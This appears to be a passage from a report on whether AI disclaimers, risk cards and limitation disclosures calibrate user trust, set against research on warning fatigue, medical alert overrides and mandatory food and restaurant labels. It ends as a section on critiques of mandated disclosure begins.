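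Only the language model's explanations helped people beat the AI's own score of 60%. Probabilities, which had looked most promising for the visual puzzles, led to the lowest score. The groups had 20 people each, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the advantage of the explanations was large.

Explanations don't always help people catch mistakes. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Links to sources increased reliance on correct answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on incorrect ones. The results are compatible if people benefit from whatever lets them check the answer. Readers can test a logical argument mostly from what it contains, but they need an outside source to check a factual claim.

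A trial of short videos also fits this idea. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed people five-minute videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. In the second of their two studies, with 604 people, the machine video made people less likely to rely on answers with logical inconsistencies, which readers can notice for themselves.

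These results support Cabrera and colleagues' rule that a description should be actionable. For example, "Often wrong about local building rules" could be followed by "look them up on your council's website".

### Disclosing a specific limitation

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested a limitation disclosure on 418 UK adults. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) Participants read an introduction to a system that estimates whether a skin lesion is melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and then rated its predictions in 15 cases. There were five introductions:

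- One had no example predictions.
- One had examples of confident predictions.
- One had examples of unconfident predictions.
- One had an example of each.
- One had an example of each and also disclosed a limitation: slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph can change the prediction a great deal, even though the lesion is the same.

For each case, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. The researchers measured calibration as the distance between these ratings and the system's real performance. They used six benchmarks for real performance, including the share of correct predictions among the cases a person had seen.

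Only the disclosure reliably affected calibration, and only in the ratings of single cases, not in a general questionnaire about trust. People who read the disclosure differed significantly from people who had seen no examples on three of the six benchmarks for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. However, they did not differ significantly from people who read the same introduction without the limitation. That comparison is the fairest test of the disclosure, so the evidence that the added sentence helped is weak.

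The cases participants saw and the introductions mattered about equally for how much they trusted the AI. Participants saw one of five sets of cases, and the set explained 6.4% of the variation in their trust ratings, while the introductions explained another 5.4%. The researchers conclude that experience mattered more than any introduction. In their analysis, the set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated participants' trust was, and the introductions added about 3%. But part of that 31% comes from how they measured calibration. If everyone rated every prediction at 70, people whose set contained 70% correct predictions would be perfectly calibrated and people whose set contained 50% would be off by 20 points, though neither group had learned anything.

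Calibration also didn't improve over the 15 cases, which may be because participants never learned which predictions were correct. Users of a real skin app don't find out either unless they see a doctor, so they can't count on learning from experience what a summary leaves out.

The disclosed limitation was also hard to use, because someone looking at a finished prediction can't easily tell whether a slightly brighter photograph would have changed it. Advice such as "Take three photographs, and see a doctor if the results differ" would have given people a way to check. The study couldn't have measured the benefit of such advice, since participants rated predictions and never had to decide what to do about a lesion.

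### Risk cards instead of "AI can make mistakes"

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, November 2026) reports the most direct test of the disclaimer that chatbots now carry. In a preregistered, health-related experiment with 500 US adults, the researchers compared the disclaimer with much fuller information about risks. In a poll they cite, 32% of US adults had used a general-purpose chatbot for health information or advice in the past year.

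The 116 people in the comparison group saw only the line "AI can make mistakes" below a simulated chat. The other 384 first went through a series of cards. Each card named a risk, explained it briefly, and gave an example conversation with a note on what was wrong with the reply. In one example, someone asks how to prepare for starting a family with a partner, and the chatbot assumes the partner is a husband. Participants rated how important each card was, said whether they already knew the information, and wrote a short reflection after each set.

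The cards came in four versions. The risks came from either a general list of language model harms or a list specific to public health, but both used health examples. Half of the participants also saw cards explaining why the risks arise, for instance because a model generates text by probability and its sources are hard to trace.

Everyone then watched the same five scripted conversations, about diabetes, depressive feelings, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating. Afterwards they answered 11 questions about their trust in AI for health information and one about how confident they were in deciding when to use it.

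Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 with the disclaimer and 2.73 with the cards (d = −0.45, or just under half a standard deviation). With the cards, people thought less of the chatbot's competence, honesty and goodwill, and were less willing to depend on it, share information with it or follow its advice. The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones (d = −0.26). The cards on why risks arise had no significant effect.

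The cards did not make people more confident in deciding when to use AI, although the researchers had also predicted this. Average confidence was 3.97 with the disclaimer and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could be due to chance.

The effect on people's preference for AI over a traditional web search depended on the task:

| Health task | Effect of the cards on preference for AI (d) | Statistically significant? |
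|---|---|---|
| Help with an impairment or condition | −0.30 | Yes |
| Medical questions | −0.29 | Yes |
| Therapeutic mental health support | −0.25 | Narrowly not |
| Healthy lifestyle guidance | −0.11 | No |
| Emotional companionship | −0.07 | No |

Companionship was the only task for which every group preferred AI to a search. The researchers suggest that people value a companion for being available and not judging them, and notice these qualities more readily than the risks described on the cards.

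The cards' effects also depended on how much people knew about AI, which the researchers measured with two factual questions, including which statement best describes a language model. Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those who knew least trusted AI most and were the most confident about when to use it. The cards reduced trust most in this group, bringing it closer to the trust of people who knew more. Only people with more knowledge became more confident in their decisions after reading the cards. People who don't enjoy analytical thinking became less confident. These analyses were exploratory, and of the three significant results, only the link between knowledge and confidence would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

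The written reflections help explain why trust fell and confidence didn't rise. Some people found the examples eye-opening, and one wrote that they had thought a few of the replies were fine until they read on the card what was wrong. Others dismissed the examples as unlike their own experience, and one attributed the difference to paying $20 a month for ChatGPT. Many concluded that they should verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. One person misread an example about privacy as showing that a chatbot could retrieve a real patient's medical records.

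The experiment did not measure reliance, because nobody had to accept or reject an answer. It therefore can't show whether people with the cards would have caught more errors or rejected more good advice. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and call for studies of actual behavior. Higher confidence would not have shown appropriate reliance either, because in Bo and colleagues' trial people's confidence sometimes rose more after a wrong decision to follow or ignore the advice than after a right one.

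Unlike the other group, people with the cards had also just spent several minutes rating the importance of one danger after another, and some may have guessed which answer the researchers expected. A notice that users can skip would probably lower trust less.

The cards also gave no failure rates, which is an important difference from a behavior summary. The researchers argue that nobody can reliably say how often a prompt to a general chatbot leads to harm. That is a good reason not to publish a single overall figure, but testers already measure how often models get particular kinds of questions wrong. A card that read "wrong in 12 out of 100 questions about drug interactions; ask a pharmacist" would have shown readers what to verify and how.

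### Is lower trust a gain in itself?

Zhou and colleagues see the fall in trust as a correction, arguing that people who knew little about AI trusted it too much and that the cards moved them toward the judgment of people who knew more. If most users trust AI too much at first, even a blunt warning moves them in the right direction.

This is plausible, but the study did not measure how much trust the chatbot deserved. It used the views of better-informed people as the standard, and two factual questions are a weak basis for deciding who is well informed. Those people might also trust AI too little.

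Whether general distrust helps also depends on what people do instead of following the AI. If they override n answers at random, the average change in the number of right answers is:

n × (h − a)

Here a is the AI's accuracy, and h is the accuracy of whatever replaces it. In the worked example, 15 × (0.60 − 0.90) gives the loss of 4.5 right answers. General distrust of the AI increases the number of right answers only if the alternative is more accurate. It can also be wise when a wrong answer would be dangerous and doing nothing is safe, as when someone is deciding whether to take an unfamiliar drug and can wait until the morning.

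The reply is therefore strongest for people who can easily consult someone more accurate. Suppose the user in the example takes 15 randomly chosen questions to a doctor who gets 98% of them right. The user then gets 15 × (0.98 − 0.90) = 1.2 more right answers on average. A web search is a weaker alternative than a doctor. The people in Zhou and colleagues' experiment whose preference for AI on medical questions weakened would benefit only if their searches led to better answers than the chatbot gave, which the study didn't test.

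As AI systems become more accurate, general distrust becomes harder to justify. Targeted distrust stays useful as long as a system has weak spots that users can recognize. The AI's accuracy is only 40% on the 15 difficult questions, so taking them to the doctor, whose accuracy is 98%, adds 15 × (0.98 − 0.40) = 8.7 right answers. That is about seven times the gain from taking 15 randomly chosen questions to the doctor.

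## Do people stop noticing labels and warnings?

The people in these AI experiments saw a disclaimer or a set of risk cards once, or at most a few times. Someone who gets 20 answers a day from a chatbot sees the line below them about 7,000 times a year. Label fatigue is the loss of attention to a label or warning after repeated exposure or because there are too many. It has three possible causes:

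- Habituation: the response to a warning fades simply because people have seen it before.
- False alarms: people learn that harm rarely follows the warning.
- Crowding: people face so many warnings that they can't give each one enough attention.

The right remedy depends on why people ignore a warning. A new design may restore attention lost to habituation, but it won't help for long if the warning is nearly always wrong.

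### Habituation to security warnings

For *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in the visual processing centers dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that. The researchers also designed a "polymorphic" warning, which changes its appearance, and people habituated to it much more slowly.

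Some of the same researchers then studied habituation over longer periods. In Vance, Jenkins and colleagues' *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), participants in a brain scanner saw 260 warnings a day for five days. Their attention partly recovered overnight but still declined over the five days.

For a more realistic test, the researchers followed 102 students for three weeks. Each weekday, the students downloaded and ranked three apps from an online store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data, and the students had passed a quiz on these rules. They saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, and about a third of these included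 a forbidden permission.

At first, the students rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, students whose warning always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose warning kept changing rejected 76%. Changing the warning's appearance prevented about two-thirds of the decline (a drop of 11 points instead of 32).

The students still cared about the risks. In a survey at the end, they rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6 out of 7 on average, compared with 2 for the harmless ones.

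False alarms may explain part of the decline, because all the apps were safe and nobody who ignored a warning came to harm. This was true in both groups, so the 21-point gap between them at the end is good evidence of habituation.

Habituation can also keep people from noticing new information. Vance and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people clicked through the same dialog box many times before its message changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. If a company updates the failure rate in a notice that otherwise looks the same, most regular users may miss it.

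### False alarms in medical software

Medical software alerts doctors when, for example, they prescribe two drugs that can interact. Doctors often override these alerts and go ahead with the prescription. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites override rates of 49% to 96%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at one Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020.

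An override doesn't always mean the doctor ignored the alert. The Saudi doctors' most common reasons for overriding were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). They may have acted on the alert and still prescribed the drug, or they may have picked whichever reason closed the window fastest.

Ancker and colleagues examined the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in primary care in and around New York City. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders about recommended care and about 1,000 drug alerts a year, and accepted roughly a fifth of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

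About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts were repeats, meaning the same clinician had already seen them for the same patient that year. The researchers couldn't review more than a million alerts by hand, so they treated repeats as a rough measure of false alarms. For every 5-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats, clinicians became 10% less likely to accept a reminder. Once they had overridden a drug alert, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats. That can be reasonable, since a doctor who has judged a drug combination safe for a patient may have no reason to reconsider it at every renewal.

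The study also tested for habituation by tracking how often clinicians accepted six newly introduced reminders. If repetition alone were the problem, acceptance of each reminder should have fallen over time. It fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season.

This is weak evidence against habituation, because the clinicians were already seeing thousands of similar alerts a year and may have been used to the format before the new reminders appeared. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

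Clinicians can keep acting on an alert for years if it is usually relevant. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%), and the yearly share stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024. They accepted 40% of the alerts for patients who had taken these drugs before, but about 96% of the alerts for other patients.

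A disclaimer below every chatbot answer also produces false alarms. If the chatbot gets 2 in 100 answers wrong, people who follow the disclaimer and check every answer will find no error 98 times out of 100. The share of unnecessary checks grows as the chatbot becomes more accurate.

### Crowding: Proposition 65 and cookie banners

Even accurate warnings can lose their effect when there are too many. In the New York records, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional one they received per visit. Clinicians who received more reminders may have had more complicated patients, but the result held after the researchers adjusted for this. Ancker and colleagues also cite a randomized trial of public health messages in which each extra message per week lowered the odds of remembering the content by 41%.

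California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, shows how warnings multiply. Businesses with ten or more employees must warn people before exposing them to any of roughly 900 chemicals that the state has linked to cancer or reproductive harm. A business that omits a required warning risks a penalty of up to $2,500 a day per violation, and private parties can sue to enforce the law. Since there is no comparable penalty for an unnecessary warning, many businesses post one as a precaution. The notices are now so common, in parking garages and hotels and on furniture and kitchenware, that they do little to help people choose between two products.

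California has tried to make the notices more informative. Since 2018, the standard version has had to name at least one chemical, but businesses could use a short version that named none. Under rules that took effect in January 2025, the short version must name at least one too, and businesses have until 2028 to switch. This should discourage some precautionary notices, because businesses have to find out which chemical they are warning about. However, they still have a reason to warn too much, because they can be penalized for a missing notice but not for a useless one. The fines in New York's vetoed bill on AI disclaimers had the same imbalance.

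Cookie banners, which ask website visitors for permission to track them, are the most familiar example of crowding online. In a preliminary paper, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin's *Data Sharing and Website Competition* (2024), people installed a browser extension that controlled which banners they saw. During a week of ordinary browsing, one group could get a banner every 10 minutes and the other every 60 minutes. The first group saw 76% more banners, but the two groups' choices did not differ.

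In both groups, however, people became more likely over time to close the banner without choosing. About 60% of users thought that closing it rejected all cookies, but it left their settings unchanged. The experiment provides no evidence that more banners cause more fatigue, at least within a week. But people had been clicking through banners for years before the experiment, so it can't show how they would behave if banners were rare.

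The European Union is trying to reduce the number of cookie banners. *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) reported in June that a proposed reform could have removed most of them, but that member states wanted to delete the relevant article from the reform after intense lobbying. The position member states adopted on October 21 would require websites to wait four months after a refusal before asking again, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). Some uses of cookies, such as limiting how often a person sees an advertisement, would no longer need consent.

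Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Daten-Omnibus* that the proposed law places no duty on browsers, which could have passed on a user's choice automatically. It hasn't been adopted yet, and the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. The four-month wait would help people who refuse, but they would still have to answer each new website separately.

### Warnings that people do heed

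People still heed some warnings that they see often. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analyzed more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox users saw in May and June 2013. Users continued to the site after only 9% to 23% of the warnings about malicious or fraudulent websites. These warnings filled the page and interrupted what people were doing. They were also almost never wrong, so their design wasn't the only reason people heeded them.

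Browsers also warn users when they can't verify a website's identity. The cause is often a faulty setup on a harmless site, so false alarms are common. Firefox users continued past 33.0% of these warnings and Chrome users past 70.2%. One difference was that Firefox could remember a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning on every visit.

Akhawe and Felt describe a user who leaves one site that triggers a warning but visits another nine times. Because Chrome repeats the warning on each visit, the same behavior would count as continuing past nine of ten warnings in Chrome but one of two in Firefox. Part of the gap between the browsers therefore reflects how often each shows the warning, though the repetition may also have tired Chrome's users. Google later redesigned the Chrome warning, and the share of people who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.

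The data also contain signs of fatigue. Chrome users continued past 81.8% of warnings about the most common identity problem but only 57.4% of the much rarer warnings about expired certificates. They also clicked through the common warning faster.

In *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, Malkin and Egelman (2018) asked more than 6,000 people why they had just heeded or ignored a real warning. The reasons varied with the situation, and no single problem, such as habituation, explained most of the poor decisions. People may not always recognize their own habituation, but the result suggests that fatigue does not explain every ignored warning.

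### Attention to warnings about AI

Unlike the browser warnings that worked, the disclaimer on a chatbot doesn't interrupt anyone, always looks the same, and appears whether the answer is right or wrong. It is more like the small lock icon that browsers have used to mark a secure connection. Akhawe and Felt describe an eye-tracking study in which none of the 16 participants looked at the icon while browsing normally.

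There is little direct evidence on chatbots. Nobody appears to have published a study that tracks users' attention to a permanent disclaimer over weeks or months.

The same gap exists for the periodic reminders that some states require from companion chatbots. New York requires one at least every three hours during continuing use. Users' attention might partly recover in three hours, but the students in the app study heeded warnings less and less even though they saw only a few a day. Most users also already know the information in the reminder.

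Some warnings largely disappeared before anyone could measure whether people had stopped reading them. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, asking each question three times. They counted a disclaimer only if the answer explicitly said something like "I am not qualified to give medical advice", so advice to see a doctor didn't count.

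| Year of release | Answers with a medical disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 (one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The averages combine models with very different disclaimer rates. Gemini 1.5 Flash, released in 2024, included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers, while GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both released in 2025, never did. The researchers used the models directly rather than through chat apps, so the figures exclude any fixed disclaimer that an app displays. Models released since early 2025 may behave differently.

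Fewer disclaimers could be an improvement if the remaining ones appeared where the danger was greatest. There was some sign of this with medical images, where models added disclaimers more often when the image showed a serious condition. But with written questions, none of the 2025 models included a disclaimer in any answer about emergencies, drug safety or test results. The few that remained were in answers about symptoms, treatment and mental health.

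Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case. The evidence on false alarms supports adapting the disclaimer but not including it in every answer. A warning on the answer to a harmless question about sore muscles could make people less likely to read the warning on an answer about mixing drugs.

A long-term study of this would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could randomly assign new chatbot users to a fixed disclaimer, a changing one, or warnings only on risky answers, and follow them for three months. They could occasionally insert a harmless, checkable error and record who catches it. They should also record how often people check correct answers.

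### Remedies and their costs

The most promising remedy is to warn people only when a case is risky. The dog app would show a warning only on photographs of partly hidden dogs. That warning would be relevant 24% of the time, compared with 6% for a warning on every photograph.

When some content carries warnings, people may take the absence of a warning as a sign of safety. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook and colleagues showed people true and false news headlines. Without any labels, people were willing to share about 30% of the false ones. When some false headlines carried a warning, people were willing to share 16% of those, but 36% of the false headlines without one. The increase disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as true.

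The dog app would have the same problem, because 36 of its 60 errors are on photographs of whole dogs, which would have no warning. Suppose users normally check 20% of the 1,000 test photographs and notice every error in the photographs they check, so they catch 12 of the 60. If the targeted warning leads them to check 80% of the 100 photographs of hidden dogs, they catch about 19 errors there. Even if they check none of the other photographs, they catch more errors than before, with 80 checks instead of 200.

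The result depends on how many of the errors the warning covers. If the hidden dogs accounted for only 6 of the 60 errors, users who relied entirely on the warning would catch about 5 instead of 12. A company should therefore measure what share of errors its warning covers. It should also state the failure rate for unmarked answers, for example with "No warning: still wrong in 4 out of 100", which is less reassuring than a blank space.

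Varying the form of a warning is the best-supported way to reduce habituation, but the students' attention still declined. People also find information faster in a familiar layout, and a summary that keeps changing is harder to compare with other products' summaries. Each new wording would need its own comprehension test. Varying only the color or symbol avoids most of these problems, though a screen full of flashing, jiggling warnings would again be crowded.

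Another remedy is to make people do something before they can continue. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, in *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), had people respond to the same pop-up repeatedly and then changed part of its text. With the ordinary pop-up, more repetition cut to a third the share of people who responded to the change, but it didn't reduce that share in two versions that made people interact with the text itself.

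This takes up users' time. A 5-second action repeated for 20 answers a day adds up to 10 hours a year. Some hospitals reduce the burden by asking doctors to justify an override only for the most serious alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, reports that this and similar approaches have proved feasible at single sites. A chatbot could likewise ask users to confirm a drug's name and dose before it answers a question about medication, but require no confirmation before it suggests a recipe.

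A company could also show the summary only once, at the start. This avoids repetition, but users would probably forget the numbers, as Brick and colleagues' participants did. The timing is also poor, because people who have just installed an app want to use it. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, clinicians typically reported dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's record, because they had opened it for another purpose.

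People can return to a summary kept behind a link, but few are likely to do so unprompted. Users clicked the "Help me understand" button in Chrome's warning about unverified websites 1.6% of the time.

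## What do mandatory product labels change?

Mandatory labels can benefit even people who don't read them, if companies improve their products because of what the labels will show. *The estimated impact of mandatory front-of-pack nutrition labelling policies on adult obesity*, a modeling study for England, includes both buyers choosing differently and manufacturers changing their recipes. Governments have required labels on food, restaurants, cars and appliances for long enough to show roughly how much each kind of change achieves.

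### What buyers do

Calorie labels lead people to choose fewer calories, but only slightly. The Cochrane review *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2025) covers 25 studies, most of them in real restaurants, cafeterias and supermarkets. With a label, people chose 11 fewer calories in a meal of 600, a reduction of 1.8%. The reviewers rate the certainty of this figure, based on 16 randomized studies with 9,850 participants, as high.

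The amount people ate fell by more, 35 calories or 5.9%, but that result has low certainty. It comes from eight studies, most of them short and done in laboratories. Of the 25 studies in the review, 18 covered only people of high socioeconomic status. The main search for studies ended in August 2021, and the review did not examine how restaurants or manufacturers responded to the labels.

A French trial tested whether a better design would achieve more. Four labels were candidates for official approval in 2016, and the health authorities asked researchers to compare them in shops. For *Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases* (2020), Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues put 1.9 million stickers on 1,266 products. Each label appeared in ten supermarkets for ten weeks, and another 20 had no stickers. Interviewers also asked shoppers whether they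 had noticed the labels and had them rank three foods by nutritional quality. Before the trial, shoppers ranked the foods using the table on the back of the package.

| Label | What it shows | Noticed by | Correct ranking, before and with the label | Purchases of the healthiest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutri-Score | One grade from A to E, colored green to orange | 48% | 56%, then 89% | Up 14% |
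| SENS | One of four colored triangles, with advice on how often to eat the food | 46% | 65%, then 79% | No clear change |
| Nutri-Couleurs | The amount of each nutrient, marked red, amber or green | 31% | 61%, then 28% | Up 8%, borderline significant |
| Nutri-Repère | The amount of each nutrient, with blue bars | 37% | 61%, then 21% | No clear change |

Nutri-Score did best. It led people to buy more of the healthiest foods, but not significantly less of the others. The average quality of the labeled food in their baskets improved by 2.5%, which was not significant at the usual 5% level. People can understand a label and still change very little of what they buy. Confusion can't explain the small effect here, because 89% of shoppers could rank the foods correctly once an interviewer pointed them to the grade.

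In an earlier laboratory experiment, the same four labels had effects that were on average 17 times as large as in the supermarkets. People shopped from a paper catalog, then did so again minutes later with labels on every product. They had to buy some of what they chose, so the choices were real. Dubois and colleagues suggest that the laboratory shoppers paid more attention because the labels had just appeared and because they knew someone was studying their choices. In the supermarkets, the novelty may have worn off, and many products had no label because manufacturers took part voluntarily.

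Both studies ranked Nutri-Score first, so laboratory experiments may be a fair way to choose between designs even when they greatly overstate the effect. The AI experiments in earlier sections resemble the catalog more than the supermarket, so they may also overstate effects. Another team had used the catalog results to forecast that Nutri-Score could prevent about 7,680 deaths in France, and Dubois and colleagues want that forecast recalculated with the much smaller effects they found.

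### What makers do

Food labels have led some manufacturers to change their products much more than buyers changed their diets. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin et al., 2019) combined 60 studies and found that labeling reduced the artificial trans fat in products by 64.3%, the sodium in products by 8.9%, and people's energy intake by 6.6%.

The trans fat figure comes from only three studies, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 37.5% to 91.1%. The sodium figure comes from four studies, with a range of 0.6% to 17.3%. Some governments were also restricting trans fat over the same period, so labels were not the only pressure on manufacturers. *Systematic review of dietary trans-fat reduction interventions* found no empirical study that isolated the effect of trans fat labels.

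The two routes are easier to separate in Chile. Since 2016, packaged foods there have had to carry a black warning label for each limit they exceed on sugar, calories, sodium or saturated fat. In *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023) studied the breakfast cereal purchases of 524,000 regular Walmart customers. They also asked 1,500 people in Argentina, which had no such labels at the time, to estimate each cereal's sugar and calorie content.

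Buyers responded to labels that gave them new information. Demand for cereals that people had wrongly thought healthy fell 40% relative to unlabeled ones, and the drop lasted. Demand for cereals that people already knew were sugary dipped slightly and then recovered.

Manufacturers responded too, lowering the concentration of sugar in cereals by 11.5% and of calories by 2.8%, often to just below the legal limit. To compare the two routes, the researchers built a model of the market and estimated what the labels were worth to consumers, taking health, price and taste into account:

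| What the model allows | Gain per person per year |
|---|---|
| Buyers react, but makers change nothing | $0.27 |
| Makers also change their prices | $0.25 |
| Makers also change their recipes | $0.46 |

The gain is about 70% larger when makers can respond fully, even though the healthier recipes cost more to produce. All these amounts are small, partly because the average customer spent only about $25 a year on cereal. A warning that is either present or absent leaves out most of the information, and the labels achieved just 8% of the gain consumers would get from knowing exactly what was in every product.

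The best limit also depends on whether makers change their recipes. In a simplified version of the model that covers only sugar, the best limit would be 16.5 grams per 100 grams if recipes never changed, because that is where a label gives buyers the most information. When makers can respond, the best limit is 8.5 grams, which leads them to remove more sugar and raises the gain to consumers by 20%. A regulator who tests a label only on readers could therefore set the wrong limit.

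In *Food Labeling Policies*, Barahona, Otero and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to all the food that Walmart's customers bought. Sugar per dollar spent fell by 9% and calories by 6%. People switched to healthier products of the same kind, such as a different cereal, but hardly ever switched between kinds, such as from cookies to yogurt.

Food makers changed the recipes for nearly all yogurts over the limits, but for only 5% of the labeled cookies. Low-cost sweeteners can replace sugar in yogurt without changing the taste much, but sugar also gives cookies their bulk, and they may crumble without it.

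These totals compare purchases before and after the law in a single chain, so other changes in Chile could have contributed. They are still a useful check on forecasts. The English model uses an assumed 12.9% cut in the energy people buy in packaged food due to warning labels, before counting any new recipes. In Chile, changes in purchases and recipes together reduced calories per dollar by about half that percentage.

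### Grades against numbers

Grades seemed to work better than numbers in the French ranking test, but the main reason may be that the numbers were for portions of different sizes. Only 21% of shoppers ranked the foods correctly with Nutri-Repère's amounts and bars, compared with the 17% expected from random guessing. Before the trial, 61% of shoppers in the same stores had succeeded with the table on the back, which also consists of numbers. In the EU, that table gives amounts per 100 grams, while Nutri-Repère gave them per suggested portion, which varies between foods.

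Los Angeles restaurants are the best-known example of labeling with grades. In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Within a month, the county voted to make restaurants display their health inspection grade, an A, B or C, in the window. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but customers hadn't seen the results at the door.

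*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that restaurant hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned 5% more than those with a B. Higher scores could have come from cleaner kitchens or from more generous inspectors, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital records. Hospitalizations for foodborne illness appeared to fall by 20%, which suggested that the kitchens were cleaner.

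*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted grading after the hospital finding, and that officials or commentators cited the finding in 61% of the debates the paper identified. Ho and colleagues had planned to build on the finding in their own trial near Seattle, but they found that it didn't hold up.

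The original data began in 1995, just after a large salmonella outbreak in Southern California, and illness was already falling when the cards arrived. The original method also produces a large "effect" of grading in nearby counties that never changed their policies. When Ho and colleagues used those counties for comparison, the original model still showed a drop of about a quarter in Los Angeles. The drop disappeared once they let trends in foodborne and other digestive illnesses differ in the comparison counties too.

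In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply*, Jin and Leslie (2019) stand by their finding of a decline relative to the rest of California but agree that it is insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the cards may have had effects beyond the county. That is possible, but such effects would make the benefit very hard to distinguish from the end of an outbreak.

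Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so customers probably did respond to the grades. Without the hospital result, though, it is much less clear that the food became safer. The Transparency Policy Project still cites the falls in illness, but it also mentions some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time. Los Angeles County introduced letter grades and window signs together, so its results cannot show that letters work better than numbers.

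Numbers can mislead people as well when they are on the wrong scale. American fuel economy figures give miles per gallon (mpg), but a driver pays for gallons:

gallons used = miles driven / mpg

Richard Larrick and Jack Soll of Duke University showed in 2008 that people misjudge savings because of this. Their examples, as Duke Today (2008) reports them, include replacing a car that gets 34 mpg with one that gets 50, and replacing one that gets 18 with one that gets 28. The first change looks bigger, since it adds 16 mpg instead of 10. Over 10,000 miles, the results are:

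- From 34 to 50 mpg: 294 − 200 = 94 gallons saved
- From 18 to 28 mpg: 556 − 357 = 198 gallons saved, allowing for rounding

Grist describes a question from the same research in which a town can replace 100 of its vehicles. Replacing 15 mpg vehicles with 19 mpg ones saves 14,035 gallons, while replacing 34 mpg vehicles with 44 mpg ones saves only 6,684. Most people chose the second option.

The researchers corrected people's mistaken impressions by giving them gallons per 100 miles instead. US labels now include a figure of this kind, though less prominently than miles per gallon, according to Macmillan.

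A company could create the same illusion by advertising how many answers its chatbot gives per error. Over 1,000 answers, going from 10 to 20 answers per error prevents 50 errors, while going from 50 to 100 prevents only 10, even though the second change sounds bigger. A failure rate per 100 answers avoids this problem because equal drops in the rate prevent equal numbers of errors.

Grades go out of date as products improve. The EU's energy labels originally graded appliances from A to G. As more models reached the top, the EU added A+, A++ and A+++, so an appliance marked A+ could be among the least efficient on sale. In 2021, the EU began returning products to an A to G scale and left the top class almost empty. A refrigerator could drop from A+++ to B or lower without using more electricity. If further progress is likely, the European Commission must consider another rescaling when 30%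 of the units sold in a product group are in class A, or half are in A and B.

AI systems would reach the top of a fixed scale much faster, judging by how quickly scores on AA-Omniscience have risen. Frequent rescaling would keep the grades useful but confuse anyone who remembered the old ones. A count such as "wrong in 4 out of 100" needs no rescaling, as long as the test stays the same.

Grades are most useful for choosing between products. An overall B does little to help a user decide whether to check a chatbot's answer about a drug dose, so a summary with a grade would still need failure rates.

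### The case against mandated disclosure

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider reject mandatory disclosure altogether, calling it a "spectacular failure", a phrase that Ho and colleagues quote. They argue that disclosure works only if lawmakers identify the right information, companies present it properly, and people notice it, understand it and use it well.

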